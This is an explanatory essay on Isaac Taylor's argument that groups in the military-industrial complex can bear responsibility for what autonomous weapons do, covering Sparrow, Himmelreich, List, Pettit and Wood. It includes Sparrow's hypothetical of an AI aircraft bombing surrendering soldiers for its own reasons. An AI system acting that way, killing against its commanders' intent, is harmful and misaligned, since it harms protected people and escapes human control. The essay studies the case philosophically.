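# Isaac Taylor's "Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?"

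## Why autonomous weapons might leave no one responsible

Isaac Taylor is a Reader in practical philosophy at Stockholm University. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor (2021) answers the objection that nobody could fairly be blamed for what autonomous weapons do. Taylor argues that responsibility can fall on organised groups within the military-industrial complex (the network of armed forces, government bodies and arms firms that develop, buy and use weapons) and on the complex as a whole.

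An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS, and campaigners call it a killer robot. States have never agreed on one definition. The operator of a remotely piloted drone picks each target, and the crew of a rocket-defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome only supervises and can step in, but with a fully autonomous weapon no one chooses the targets or supervises. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the philosophical debate, traces the alarm about these weapons to a combination of features: they select their own targets, can go on the offensive, aim at people, and rely on machine learning, so their behaviour depends on past data as well as written rules. A UN panel of experts reported that one such drone, the Kargu-2, may have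 hunted retreating soldiers in Libya. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to keep discussing these weapons until 2028, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of blame or punishment for an outcome. A person can cause an outcome, or have to pay for it, without being morally responsible for it. Philosophers usually require moral agency, which is roughly the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. They also require some control over what happened and knowledge, or at least the chance to know, of what the act might lead to. A toddler who fires a loaded gun lacks moral agency. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled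 vial lacks knowledge.

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no one can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004, in an article about learning machines in general. Normally a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product and a user for misusing a sound one. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division, because neither party can foresee what it will do. According to the summary of Matthias in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must then either ban the machine or live with the gap.

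Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a stricter definition. A gap arises if and only if something that can act but is not a moral agent does x, no one is responsible for x, and a human who had done x would have been responsible for it. This excludes landslides, which cannot act, but Himmelreich admits that it includes animals, and hardly anyone thinks it is a scandal when no one is to blame for a dog bite. So someone who objects to autonomous weapons on this ground has to show that the gap exists and explain why it is bad.

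### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has reasons for bombing them, and does not do so because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too much of a burden, or the sight of the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the machine made the decision.

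Programmers are at fault if they were careless. If they were careful and warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. Sparrow puts more weight on a second reason not to blame careful programmers, which is that a learning system may act more on its experience than on its original programming. The more autonomous the system is, the less its makers can predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

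Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow takes that option seriously. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss their targets, and is responsible for the resulting deaths. The same rule might work for autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable, but armies want them because they are supposed to choose targets well. Once a weapon chooses its own targets, the officer's order influences the result but does not determine it, so punishing the officer means punishing a person for a decision they did not make. Sparrow argues that blaming the officer becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous, and at some point becomes unfair, though he does not say when.

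The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but on Sparrow's view none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that moves us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person whose death in battle mattered as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it instead of a soldier.

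Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but do not understand the moral weight of those choices well enough to deserve punishment. Autonomous weapons seem likely to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Requiring human approval for every strike would avoid this problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop that requirement. Combat is getting too fast for human reactions, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and once one country drops the requirement, others will have a strong incentive to follow.

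All this shows, at most, that no one would be responsible. To conclude that using the weapons is wrong, Sparrow adds the premise that a war is fought justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. Killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin", and it leaves their relatives with no account of who killed them and why. The rules of war also require someone who can be responsible, because the rule that soldiers must spare civilians presupposes somebody who can break it, and courts cannot prosecute a crime without a culprit.

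The premise is more demanding than it looks, because accidents happen in every war. Sparrow excuses these and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. Several philosophers in Oimann's survey challenge this concession. Patrick Taylor Smith points out that human soldiers also routinely cause deaths that no one answers for. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare the weapons to a bridge built to a reasonable engineering standard. If a once-in-a-hundred-years storm brings it down, the deaths may be nobody's fault, yet we still build bridges knowing this can happen.

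The comparison fits a drone that misreads a camera image better than it fits Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers, since nothing malfunctions in that story. But this also makes the example unlike a weapon that merely makes errors, and Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. In Himmelreich's version, the drone mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets, which makes it more useful for judging weapons that armies might actually buy.

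### What a gap would cost

As Taylor reconstructs it, the objection is that using autonomous weapons creates a troubling gap, in which no human agent can properly answer for the outcomes. One could accept that the gap exists but deny that it is troubling. Taylor says that assigning responsibility to groups may close the gap "or at least reduce its costs", and reducing them is possible only if a gap can be more or less bad. Sparrow holds that fighting justly at all requires someone who can be held responsible, so for him a gap that did less harm would still rule the weapon out.

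A responsibility gap differs from a remedial gap, in which no one can be required to repair a harm or compensate for it, regardless of who is to blame. The two often need different solutions. Under a no-fault rule, a government could compensate every family that loses someone to an autonomous weapon. This would close the remedial gap without settling who, if anyone, is to blame. Proposals to deal with the weapons through state liability or the law of damages may therefore succeed completely at compensation without answering Sparrow's objection.

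Even when victims are compensated, something is lost if nobody is to blame. The losses Sparrow describes include respect for the dead, an explanation for the living, and the threat of prosecution that makes people careful. John Danaher adds a psychological problem. People who have suffered a wrong want to see someone punished for it, and if no one deserves punishment, that wish has no proper target. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. It could lead to another injustice if an angry public and a nervous army settled on some junior officer to blame. It is less clear how much weight the gap deserves. The wish to punish might be something to outgrow, and Danaher has since argued, as Oimann reports, that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome.

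### Finding an individual after all

The simplest reply would be to show that one of Sparrow's candidates was responsible all along. Himmelreich argues that the commander is responsible, and he accepts two assumptions that favour the other side, that responsibility requires control and that control has a demanding definition. On this definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and would not occur if they did not.

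Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, then loses contact with it, and the weapon bombs a target. The commander did not control the bombing of that particular target, since in similar situations the same order would have led to the bombing of a different target or none. Himmelreich calls the bombing of that target a particular outcome. He distinguishes it from the probabilistic outcome that the weapon goes out and bombs either some target or none. The commander did control the probabilistic outcome, because without the order there would have been no risk of a bombing.

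Three claims cannot all be true: that the commander lacked control over the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for that bombing. Some philosophers reject the first by accepting a weaker kind of control. Others reject the second, saying that we can be responsible for things outside our control if they result from something within it, as a drunk driver's crash results from the drinking. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk, much as a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random is responsible even though the machine picked the victim.

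This seems right as far as it goes, but controlling the probabilistic outcome amounts only to controlling whether to deploy the weapon. "Some target is bombed or no target is bombed" is true whatever happens, so it adds nothing to the fact that the weapon was sent out. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the same point more plainly, arguing that the control condition holds because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. If two commanders send out identical weapons on identical evidence, one weapon might kill surrendering soldiers while the other returns without incident. If responsibility attaches to the risk, the two commanders are equally responsible, and it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the killings in particular.

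In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept this responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". The person needs no causal link to what the machine does beyond this agreement. In exchange for the prestige of the office, the holder gives up some freedom, because their future will depend partly on what an artificial agent does.

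An arrangement like this would give the public an identifiable person to hold responsible, but it is doubtful that this person would deserve blame. A person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend defaults, but is not guilty of defaulting. Similarly, signing a blank check could make an official liable to pay, resign or even go to prison, even if the official did nothing wrong. A defender of the arrangement can answer that signing was itself a choice to allow the use of a dangerous weapon. But then the official is blamed for taking a risk, as in Himmelreich's account, and the agreement adds little.

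Taylor accepts that individuals can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do in various circumstances, but denies that this will always be possible. The limits of the two proposals make his view plausible. Oimann distinguishes easy cases, in which someone programs a weapon to attack civilians or sends it on an unlawful mission, from hard ones, in which nobody acted with bad intent or carelessly. Himmelreich's commander is blameworthy in the easy cases. For the hard ones, Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky attempt in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, but is blameworthy only if the decision was negligent, reckless or otherwise at fault. Similarly, a commander who took a reasonable risk on good evidence has to answer for it, which is worth something to the bereaved, but is not a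 fitting target of blame. Himmelreich also limits the argument to commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon.

### Too many hands?

Another reason Taylor gives for doubting that individuals can fill the gap is that so many people are involved in a weapon's life cycle, from design to use. Oimann objects that this confuses the responsibility gap with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of dividing responsibility for an outcome to which many people contributed. People do not each become less responsible just because more of them share responsibility. Ten people who together push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame. Oimann also argues that in a typical case of many hands the group is still responsible, even if it would be unfair to pass its responsibility down to the members, whereas in a responsibility gap no one is responsible.

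This is correct as a conceptual point. Sparrow's gap does not require many people, since one engineer who built, trained and launched a learning weapon alone could produce it. Having many people involved is not enough to create it either, since a thousand people could blunder into a disaster with ordinary bombs. Yet greater numbers can still make a gap more likely. When one team collects the training data, another writes the software, a third tests it and an officer who has met none of them deploys the weapon, each may know and control too little to meet the usual conditions for blame. Dividing the work this way separates the knowledge and control that would have made somebody responsible, rather than diluting responsibility that someone already has. That is enough to support Taylor's claim that numbers add to the problem.

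The objection also assumes that groups can be morally responsible, which Oimann leaves open. If they cannot, many cases of many hands also have no responsible agent, and the two problems differ less. If they can, the group behind an autonomous weapon might be responsible too, and the apparent gap might be a case of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) defends roughly this conclusion against the view that the two problems are distinct, arguing that the gap reduces either to many hands or to a question about collective agents.

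One way for Oimann to maintain that the gap remains is to define it narrowly. According to the survey, those who believe in the gap mean that no *individual* user can be morally responsible, after the fact, for what the weapon did. On that definition, the gap would remain however guilty a ministry or arms firm was, and Taylor would have to rely on the weaker claim that blaming the group reduces the gap's harmful effects.

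## How Taylor assigns responsibility to groups

Taylor does not look for an individual whom Sparrow overlooked. He turns instead to the organisations that the individuals work for. Set out in steps, his summary of the argument is this:

1. Using autonomous weapons threatens to create a troubling responsibility gap, because no human agent could properly answer for some of the outcomes.
2. Individuals can be responsible for what the weapons do in various circumstances, but not in every case.
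3. We can assign responsibilities to group agents within the military-industrial complex, and to the complex as a whole.
4. By doing so, we may be able to close the gap or at least reduce its costs.
5. Therefore, insofar as the prospect of a gap is a moral barrier to developing and deploying the weapons, their use may be permissible in more cases.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Oimann attributes two supporting points to Taylor. The point about the number of people involved supports step 2, and the distinction between responsibility gaps and remedial gaps limits what can count as closing the gap in step 4.

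The word "responsibilities" in step 3 is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which a group has when it is to blame for a harm it caused, from forward-looking responsibility, which is what we can expect the group to do to repair the harm and prevent another. Only the backward-looking kind could close the gap that Sparrow describes. A ministry that accepts a duty to investigate every wrongful strike might reduce the gap's harmful effects, but the duty does not make the ministry blameworthy for strikes that have already happened.

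### What makes a group an agent

Taylor uses the term "group agents" in the summary but names no theory of what they are. The best-known theory, from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives step 3 a fairly exact meaning. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to pursue those goals in light of what it takes to be true. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. An arms firm can meet the same conditions. Its test reports and market forecasts work as beliefs, its business plan sets its goals, and it acts by signing contracts and shipping weapons.

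List argues that a sentence like "the firm wants the contract" can be literally true of the firm, rather than short for a statement about its managers. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states, as in models of the Cold War as a game between two players. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we cannot explain otherwise. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, and List thinks workers on strike aren't either, even though they cooperate and may share an aim.

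Being an agent is not enough to deserve blame, since sharks are agents and we don't blame them. Pettit sets three conditions for holding a group responsible: it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in moral terms, and controls which one it takes. A defence ministry deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon seems to meet all three. Lives depend on the choice, the ministry employs lawyers and engineers who can assess the weapon, and the ministry can refuse to buy the weapon.

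### How a group can hold a view that most members reject

Blaming the ministry would add little if its decisions always matched what most of its members wanted, since we could blame those members instead. But a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. For example, a three-member board might vote separately on whether a weapon is reliable and whether it is needed, and field it only if both votes pass.

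| Member | Reliable? | Needed? | Would field it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both questions pass by two votes to one, so the board fields the weapon, although B and C would have kept it out of service. If the board had voted directly on fielding the weapon, it would have rejected it. The board cannot follow the majority in all three columns, because it would then hold that the weapon is reliable, that it is needed, and that it is not both. Any consistent position therefore overrules a majority on at least one question. A group that has to act on its judgments and defend them later needs a procedure for settling them, and that procedure may produce a result that most members disagree with.

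Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. Pettit's own example has a more extreme result, as Da Silva explains in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024). A committee at an employee-owned firm will cut pay to fund safety measures if a majority says yes on each of three issues. Every member says no to at least one issue and so opposes the cut, but each issue gets a majority and the cut goes ahead. If the weapons board added a third question, whether the weapon is lawful, and each member said no to a different question, the board would field a weapon that none of its members would have fielded.

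Suppose the weapon turns out to be unreliable and kills civilians. C voted that it was not reliable, B thought it unnecessary, and A's votes alone could not have put it into service. These excuses are imperfect, since B did vote that the weapon was reliable and all three knew that the procedure they worked under could produce this result. Still, a better procedure would be hard to design. According to Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a procedure of this general kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility (roughly, its being split among the members) only if one person dictates the outcome.

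### States, armed forces and arms firms

Organisations can be at fault in this way without any formal vote. One of Pettit's cases is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit calls this shortfall in responsibility a "deficit" and would remedy it by holding the company itself responsible.

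Something similar can happen in a state, which List also counts as a group agent. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which patients received contaminated blood products. Medical staff, managers and politicians contributed through poor licensing and procurement decisions, bad risk assessment and deceptive communication. Many of them deserve blame, but each person's share may be fairly small, given the size of their contribution and the pressures of the system. A state that acquires an autonomous weapon also has to assess risks and make procurement decisions, and can fail in the same way.

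Armed forces already make targeting decisions that no single person makes. Oimann describes Merel Ekelhof's research on a conventional air strike, in which a piloted F-16 attacks a military base with GPS-guided weapons. Other air force personnel plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies within range of the target, enters the coordinates and presses the release switch, and the weapon steers itself. If the target turned out to be a hospital, we would ask how the air force came to approve it, and few people would say that the pilot had chosen it. Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot who decides to bomb surrendering soldiers therefore exaggerates how much one person decides in today's targeting.

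Responsibility is harder to assign to arms firms. With older weapons, only the users made the critical targeting decisions, but Oimann points out that the developers of an autonomous weapon make some of them in advance. Oimann thinks it remains unclear whether this makes developers responsible for what the weapon does in use. The firm is a better candidate for responsibility than any one of its engineers, because it decides what data to collect, how long to test and what to tell the buyer. A firm that shortened its tests to meet a delivery date could be blameworthy even if each engineer did their part competently and had no way of seeing the whole project.

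### The complex as a whole

Dwight Eisenhower made the phrase "military-industrial complex" famous on 17 January 1961, when he warned of the complex's influence on American politics in his televised farewell address as US president. The armed forces get weapons from arms firms and the firms get paid, so both have a reason to keep the relationship going. The phrase fits the United States best, and its meaning is less clear elsewhere. No board governs the complex, and its members often compete with one another for contracts and budgets.

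By List's test, the complex is probably not an agent. We can explain a rising arms budget by the goals of the firms, services and politicians involved, without giving the complex a goal of its own. Taylor seems to agree, though the evidence is indirect. Oimann lists him among philosophers who consider groups "nonagential", which is puzzling because Taylor refers to "group agents" in his own summary. The most likely explanation is that Oimann's label applies to the complex as a whole, which Taylor mentions separately from the group agents within it.

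It is still unclear how a group that is not an agent could be responsible for anything. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, collective responsibility can mean either that individual agents each bear some responsibility or that a collective agent bears it. If the complex is not an agent, it can have only the first kind, which seems to add nothing to the responsibility that the ministries, services and firms already have.

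Jiang and Naumov describe a rule that does give unorganised groups a responsibility of their own. In one of their examples, three factories each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant and decide in turn whether to dump it in a river, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish. The first factory holds back and the other two dump theirs. Neither of those two could have guaranteed alone that the fish would live, but together they could have, so they are responsible as a group even though they have no common management. Under this rule, only a minimal group is responsible, meaning one that could have prevented the harm but could not have done so with any member missing.

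Two arms firms would be in the factories' position if each were ready to sell an army the same flawed weapon. But the army alone could have prevented the harm by refusing to buy it. The rule would therefore blame the army, and perhaps the two firms as a pair, but not the whole complex, which has more members than were needed to prevent the harm. The complex as a whole would be responsible only if all its members had to act together to keep the weapon out of service, which is rarely the case.

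### Does a group have any more control?

Sparrow's argument relies on the unpredictability of learning weapons. If none of a ministry's staff can predict what such a weapon will do in a particular attack, the ministry cannot either, however large it is. It would then fail Pettit's control condition for the same reason the officer does.

But a ministry, unlike an officer, controls the policy for using the weapon over many missions. Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in a thousand, and that the missions are independent. An officer who sends it out once runs a 0.1 per cent risk of a wrongful attack. A ministry that approves ten thousand missions should expect about ten wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. By the demanding definition of control that Himmelreich accepts, the officer does not control whether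 a wrongful attack happens, but the ministry very nearly does.

The ministry can also collect records from every mission, estimate the error rate, and order changes to the software or withdraw the weapon. Oimann has doubts about blaming commanders, partly because they train their human subordinates but have little influence on how an autonomous weapon learns. That learning depends largely on people away from the battlefield who work for the ministry or its suppliers, so this is a much weaker reason not to blame the organisations.

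This reply has limits. The ministry controls whether wrongful attacks happen but not who dies in them, so a bereaved family still cannot point to anyone who chose to kill their relative. The ministry may also be blameless for accepting ten wrongful attacks if human pilots would have carried out thirty on the same missions, just as a commander is blameless for taking a reasonable risk. Group responsibility is most convincing where the gap arises because an organisation has divided knowledge and control among many people. It helps much less when everyone was careful and the weapon still did something terrible, and by 2024 Taylor himself had become more sceptical.

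### Is it fair to the members?

Punishing a group usually hurts people who did nothing wrong. Taxpayers pay a ministry's fines, and an export ban on an arms firm puts cleaners out of work as well as directors. On the imaginary board, C would share the disgrace even though C judged the weapon unreliable.

Some of this unfairness comes from the penalty rather than the blame. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, separates the question of whether we can ascribe responsibility to a group from practical consequences such as fines. We can conclude that a ministry was at fault and then choose a response that spares the innocent, such as cancelling the programme or changing how the ministry approves weapons. List adds that disagreement within a group can affect how far different members are responsible for its actions, so C need not be as blameworthy as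 A.

Blaming the ministry also does not excuse a reckless officer. Thompson Chengeta, whom Oimann quotes, argues that the forms of accountability are not alternatives. But if the ministry's guilt cannot replace a guilty officer's, it is not obvious that it can replace individual guilt when no officer is guilty.

Sparrow's test for punishment makes the objection harder to answer. He holds that we can punish a machine only if it suffers, but a ministry does not suffer apart from the people in it. If punishment requires suffering, we can punish a ministry only through its members, some of whom will be innocent. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, deny that robots or collective agents can be morally responsible.

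A defender of Taylor could reply that blame can be fitting even if it does not hurt. Blaming someone is partly demanding an answer from them, and a ministry can give one. Through its members, it can understand the accusation, explain its reasons, admit wrongdoing and change its procedures. A drone like the Kargu-2 can do none of this, although List thinks some AI systems might eventually qualify as responsible agents. The reply is convincing but incomplete, because it offers little to relatives who want somebody to suffer for a killing, so part of Danaher's retribution gap would remain.

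### Can a loose network answer for anything?

A minister can answer to parliament for a ministry, and a chief executive can do so for a firm, but nobody can speak for the whole military-industrial complex. *Find the Gap* raises a related difficulty with a proposal by the philosopher Astola, who wants groups to develop stable character traits that make future wrongdoing less likely. Astola thinks a responsible group has to cultivate a collective identity, but autonomous systems typically depend on many diverse organisations. Rival arms firms and the armies that buy from them are unlikely to form such an identity.

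Ministries and arms firms may have a duty to organise themselves even if they do not yet form a group agent. Suppose a child is drowning and only a human chain can reach her. The strangers on the beach are not a group agent, but if they stand and watch, each of them has failed to help form one. Similarly, the ministries and firms may owe it to the public to create a body that investigates every wrongful attack and publishes what it finds, and we can blame them if they never create one.

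Jiang and Naumov formalize this idea. They define second-order responsibility as responsibility for the fact that no one is accountable. If nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for that lack of accountability. They also prove that when *n* agents each act once, in sequence, and the outcome breaks the rules, at least one agent is responsible at some level no higher than *n*. This does not settle who is responsible when autonomous weapons are involved, because the theorem applies to anything that makes a choice. If the weapon counts as one of the agents, the responsibility may fall on the weapon.

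The duty to organise is a plausible way to make sense of responsibility for the complex as a whole, but it changes what the members are responsible for. They would be to blame for failing to set up an investigating body, which is different from being to blame for the deaths.

### What would follow for the use of the weapons

Taylor concludes that if the argument is sound, and insofar as responsibility gaps are a moral barrier, autonomous weapons *may* be permissible in more cases. The argument does not affect other objections. Critics in Oimann's survey fear that the weapons will fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the damage. A weapon with those faults would be wrong to use even if it were clear who was responsible for it.

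How much the range grows depends on whether group responsibility closes the gap or only reduces its bad effects. If a ministry ignored the predictions in test reports and its weapon then killed civilians in just the way predicted, the ministry can fittingly be blamed for the deaths, and there is no gap. If the ministry was careful, there may be nobody to blame, but an inquiry can still give the families an explanation and lead to a safer weapon. The gap then remains, and whoever decides to use the weapon has to weigh the remaining bad effects against benefits such as sparing soldiers' lives, though Sparrow would reject any such weighing.

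Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can attribute to any person or collection of people and the amount required by robust intuitions, so a gap can be partly closed. For instance, a ministry might be to blame for poor testing but not for all the harm that followed.

A commander has to decide whether to use the weapon before anyone knows what it will do, so finding a culprit years later cannot make that decision right. Whether it is right depends on there already being an organisation, when the weapon is used, that could answer for it and would have to. A state that hides its test results and blocks inquiries may be just as blameworthy as an open one, but it does nothing to reduce the burden on the victims' families. Where the case for using a weapon depends on reducing that burden, it could be permissible for an open state to use the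 weapon and wrong for a secretive one.

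## Taylor's reassessment in 2024 and the exchange with Nathan Wood

In 2024 Taylor returned to the subject in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, which covers high-stakes uses of AI in general, including weapons. Taylor examines a recent claim by philosophers and practitioners that a group might be responsible for what an AI system brings about even where no individual can be, and that we therefore have less to fear from AI than it seems. After checking this claim against existing models of collective responsibility, Taylor finds that appealing to groups is "of limited use in filling the responsibility gap". Taylor (2022) had already used the same words in the abstract of a talk to Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, a year after the article on killer robots.

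Taylor's first reason is that some models of collective responsibility do not fit the use of AI. The second is that other models may fit, but the responsibility they assign to the group is not enough to remove the problems people associate with having no one responsible.

### Where collective responsibility falls short

Taylor's abstract does not name the models, but the main ones in philosophy show how each failure could happen. One model covers people who carry out a shared plan. If three people rob a bank and one shoots a guard, we may blame all three for the death, because they planned something wrong and could see that someone might get hurt. The people behind an autonomous weapon rarely have a plan like that. The engineers who train it may never meet the officers who send it out, and if they share an aim at all, it is to hit legitimate targets. If the weapon kills surrendering soldiers,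 nobody planned the killing, and the project itself may have been lawful. The model fits better if the project was reckless from the start, but then we can probably blame some individuals too.

A different difficulty is that loose collections of people are hard to blame as a group. A city's motorists clearly cause its smog together, but blame seems to require that a decision or an attempt led to the harm, and only the individual drivers made decisions. The 2021 article's claim that the military-industrial complex as a whole can be responsible faces the same difficulty.

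A defence ministry does make decisions, so List and Pettit's theory of group agents can apply to it. Whether a ministry's guilt removes the problems caused by a responsibility gap depends on the problem. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, report that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish Sparrow's kind of gap, which they call a culpability gap, from a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decisions. A ministry that published its test records and targeting logs could close the accountability gap without closing the culpability gap.

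Deterrence is harder to restore, because the officials who approved the weapon do not pay the ministry's fine and may have retired by the time an inquiry reports. The state could threaten to prosecute them, but this would be fair only if they were individually at fault, and the responsibility gap arises because no individual is at fault.

### How much of the 2021 argument survives

When Taylor summarises the 2024 paper, he attributes the optimistic view to other people and does not mention the 2021 article or a change of mind. In 2021 he wrote that assigning responsibility to groups might close the gap or at least reduce the problems it causes, and in 2024 he denies that this would be enough to remove those problems. Both claims can be true, because assigning responsibility to groups could reduce the problems without removing them.

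In 2024, Taylor still thinks that we cannot always find a responsible individual. He also still allows that a group may sometimes be responsible, since the costs he says remain arise in cases where a group may well be responsible. But he now sees less benefit in finding such a group. We could find a guilty ministry and still face the costs that made the responsibility gap troubling. This weakens the step from group responsibility to the permissible use of autonomous weapons.

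How much it weakens that step depends on how typical weapons are of AI systems. Armed forces have a chain of command, keep records of their missions and review new weapons before they use them. A small clinic that buys diagnostic software from a foreign supplier has much less of this. Collective responsibility could therefore be of limited use across AI as a whole and still work fairly often for weapons.

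### Responsible for the deployment or for the deaths?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the search for a responsible group is mostly unnecessary in the case of weapons. In a short reply to Taylor in the same journal, Wood (2024) argues that despite the hype about autonomy, at least one human will almost always be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Wood praises Taylor's discussion of the philosophical issues but wants such discussions to start from how wars and armed forces actually work.

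Taylor (2024) replied to Wood within the year in the three-page *Responsibility for What?*. The title suggests where the two disagree, because Wood's claim covers both the decision to deploy a weapon and what the weapon then does. The part about the decision is hard to dispute, since armies control who may launch a weapon and an investigator could normally find out who gave the order. The part about what the weapon does after that is a much stronger claim.

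Suppose a commander launches a weapon to spend two hours destroying tanks in a valley, and it destroys three tanks and an ambulance. The commander launched the weapon and so must explain the launch. But if launching it was a reasonable risk, the commander is like Himmelreich's mountain rescue leader, and may not be to blame for the deaths in the ambulance.

The claim about everything that follows is also too broad if we take it literally. A commander who sends out a patrol is not automatically to blame when one of the soldiers murders a prisoner, although the murder would not have happened without the patrol. Wood has a good answer to this example. We can blame the soldier, who is a moral agent and made a choice, but a weapon is not an agent, so no other agent comes between the commander's decision and the result. But this shows only that we cannot blame the weapon. When lightning kills a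 soldier on patrol, there is no other agent either, and we blame the commander only if the commander ignored a storm warning. To hold the commander responsible for the ambulance, Wood needs to show that the commander had enough control over what the weapon would do.

### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026) takes up that task in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He defends "off-the-loop" systems, the military's term for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

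Many critics accept autonomous weapons only under "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he urged the British government to regulate the weapons, and he wanted humans to have such control over individual attacks. Wood thinks that some versions of this demand are "bans in disguise", since they never allow a weapon to operate fully autonomously. He would establish control before the launch, when the people who deploy the weapon would limit how it operates and what it may target. Each deployment would result from a particular human decision. Wood argues that the deployers then keep control and responsibility even though they cannot intervene after the launch.

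Wood's example is an office thermostat that learns from sensors how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to match. The owner can change the settings only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting there, but the thermostat cannot take this into account. Wood says the thermostat was still under the owner's control, and that the owner failed in a moral duty, possibly just by forgetting. He uses the case to argue against Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons.

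The example works as an account of control, but the owner is at fault because they knew about the visit. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, the owner would have had the same control over the thermostat and done nothing wrong. Similarly, a commander who forgets that a hospital lies inside the target area is to blame for what happens to it, but one who checks every available map and still misses a field hospital that opened an hour earlier may be blameless, despite having just as much control over the weapon. Limits set in advance make a negligent commander easier to identify, but they do not give us anyone to blame when everybody was careful.

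Wood also distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users have decided, from "will-offloading" ones, which take over the deciding. A weapon that searches a stretch of sea for one class of warship seems to extend its user's will. A weapon ordered to win a battle and left to choose its attacks would be closer to offloading. So would Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. But Wood does not believe that current or foreseeable systems are agents or make decisions in any meaningful sense, so his defence sets Sparrow's case aside as unrealistic more than it answers it.

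He also assumes that the states and companies involved are trying to obey the law, on the grounds that rules would have no effect on those that are not. This assumption is reasonable for deciding whether a lawful use is possible, but it leaves open what to do about a state that deliberately sets loose limits.

One officer rarely sets all the limits. Engineers decide which settings the weapon offers, lawyers and planners approve some of them, and the officer chooses among those. If the approved settings were too loose, the air force or ministry may be more at fault than the officer. Wood's account is therefore compatible with Taylor's claim that organisations can be responsible, though Wood thinks an individual will nearly always be responsible too.

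### Whom people blame

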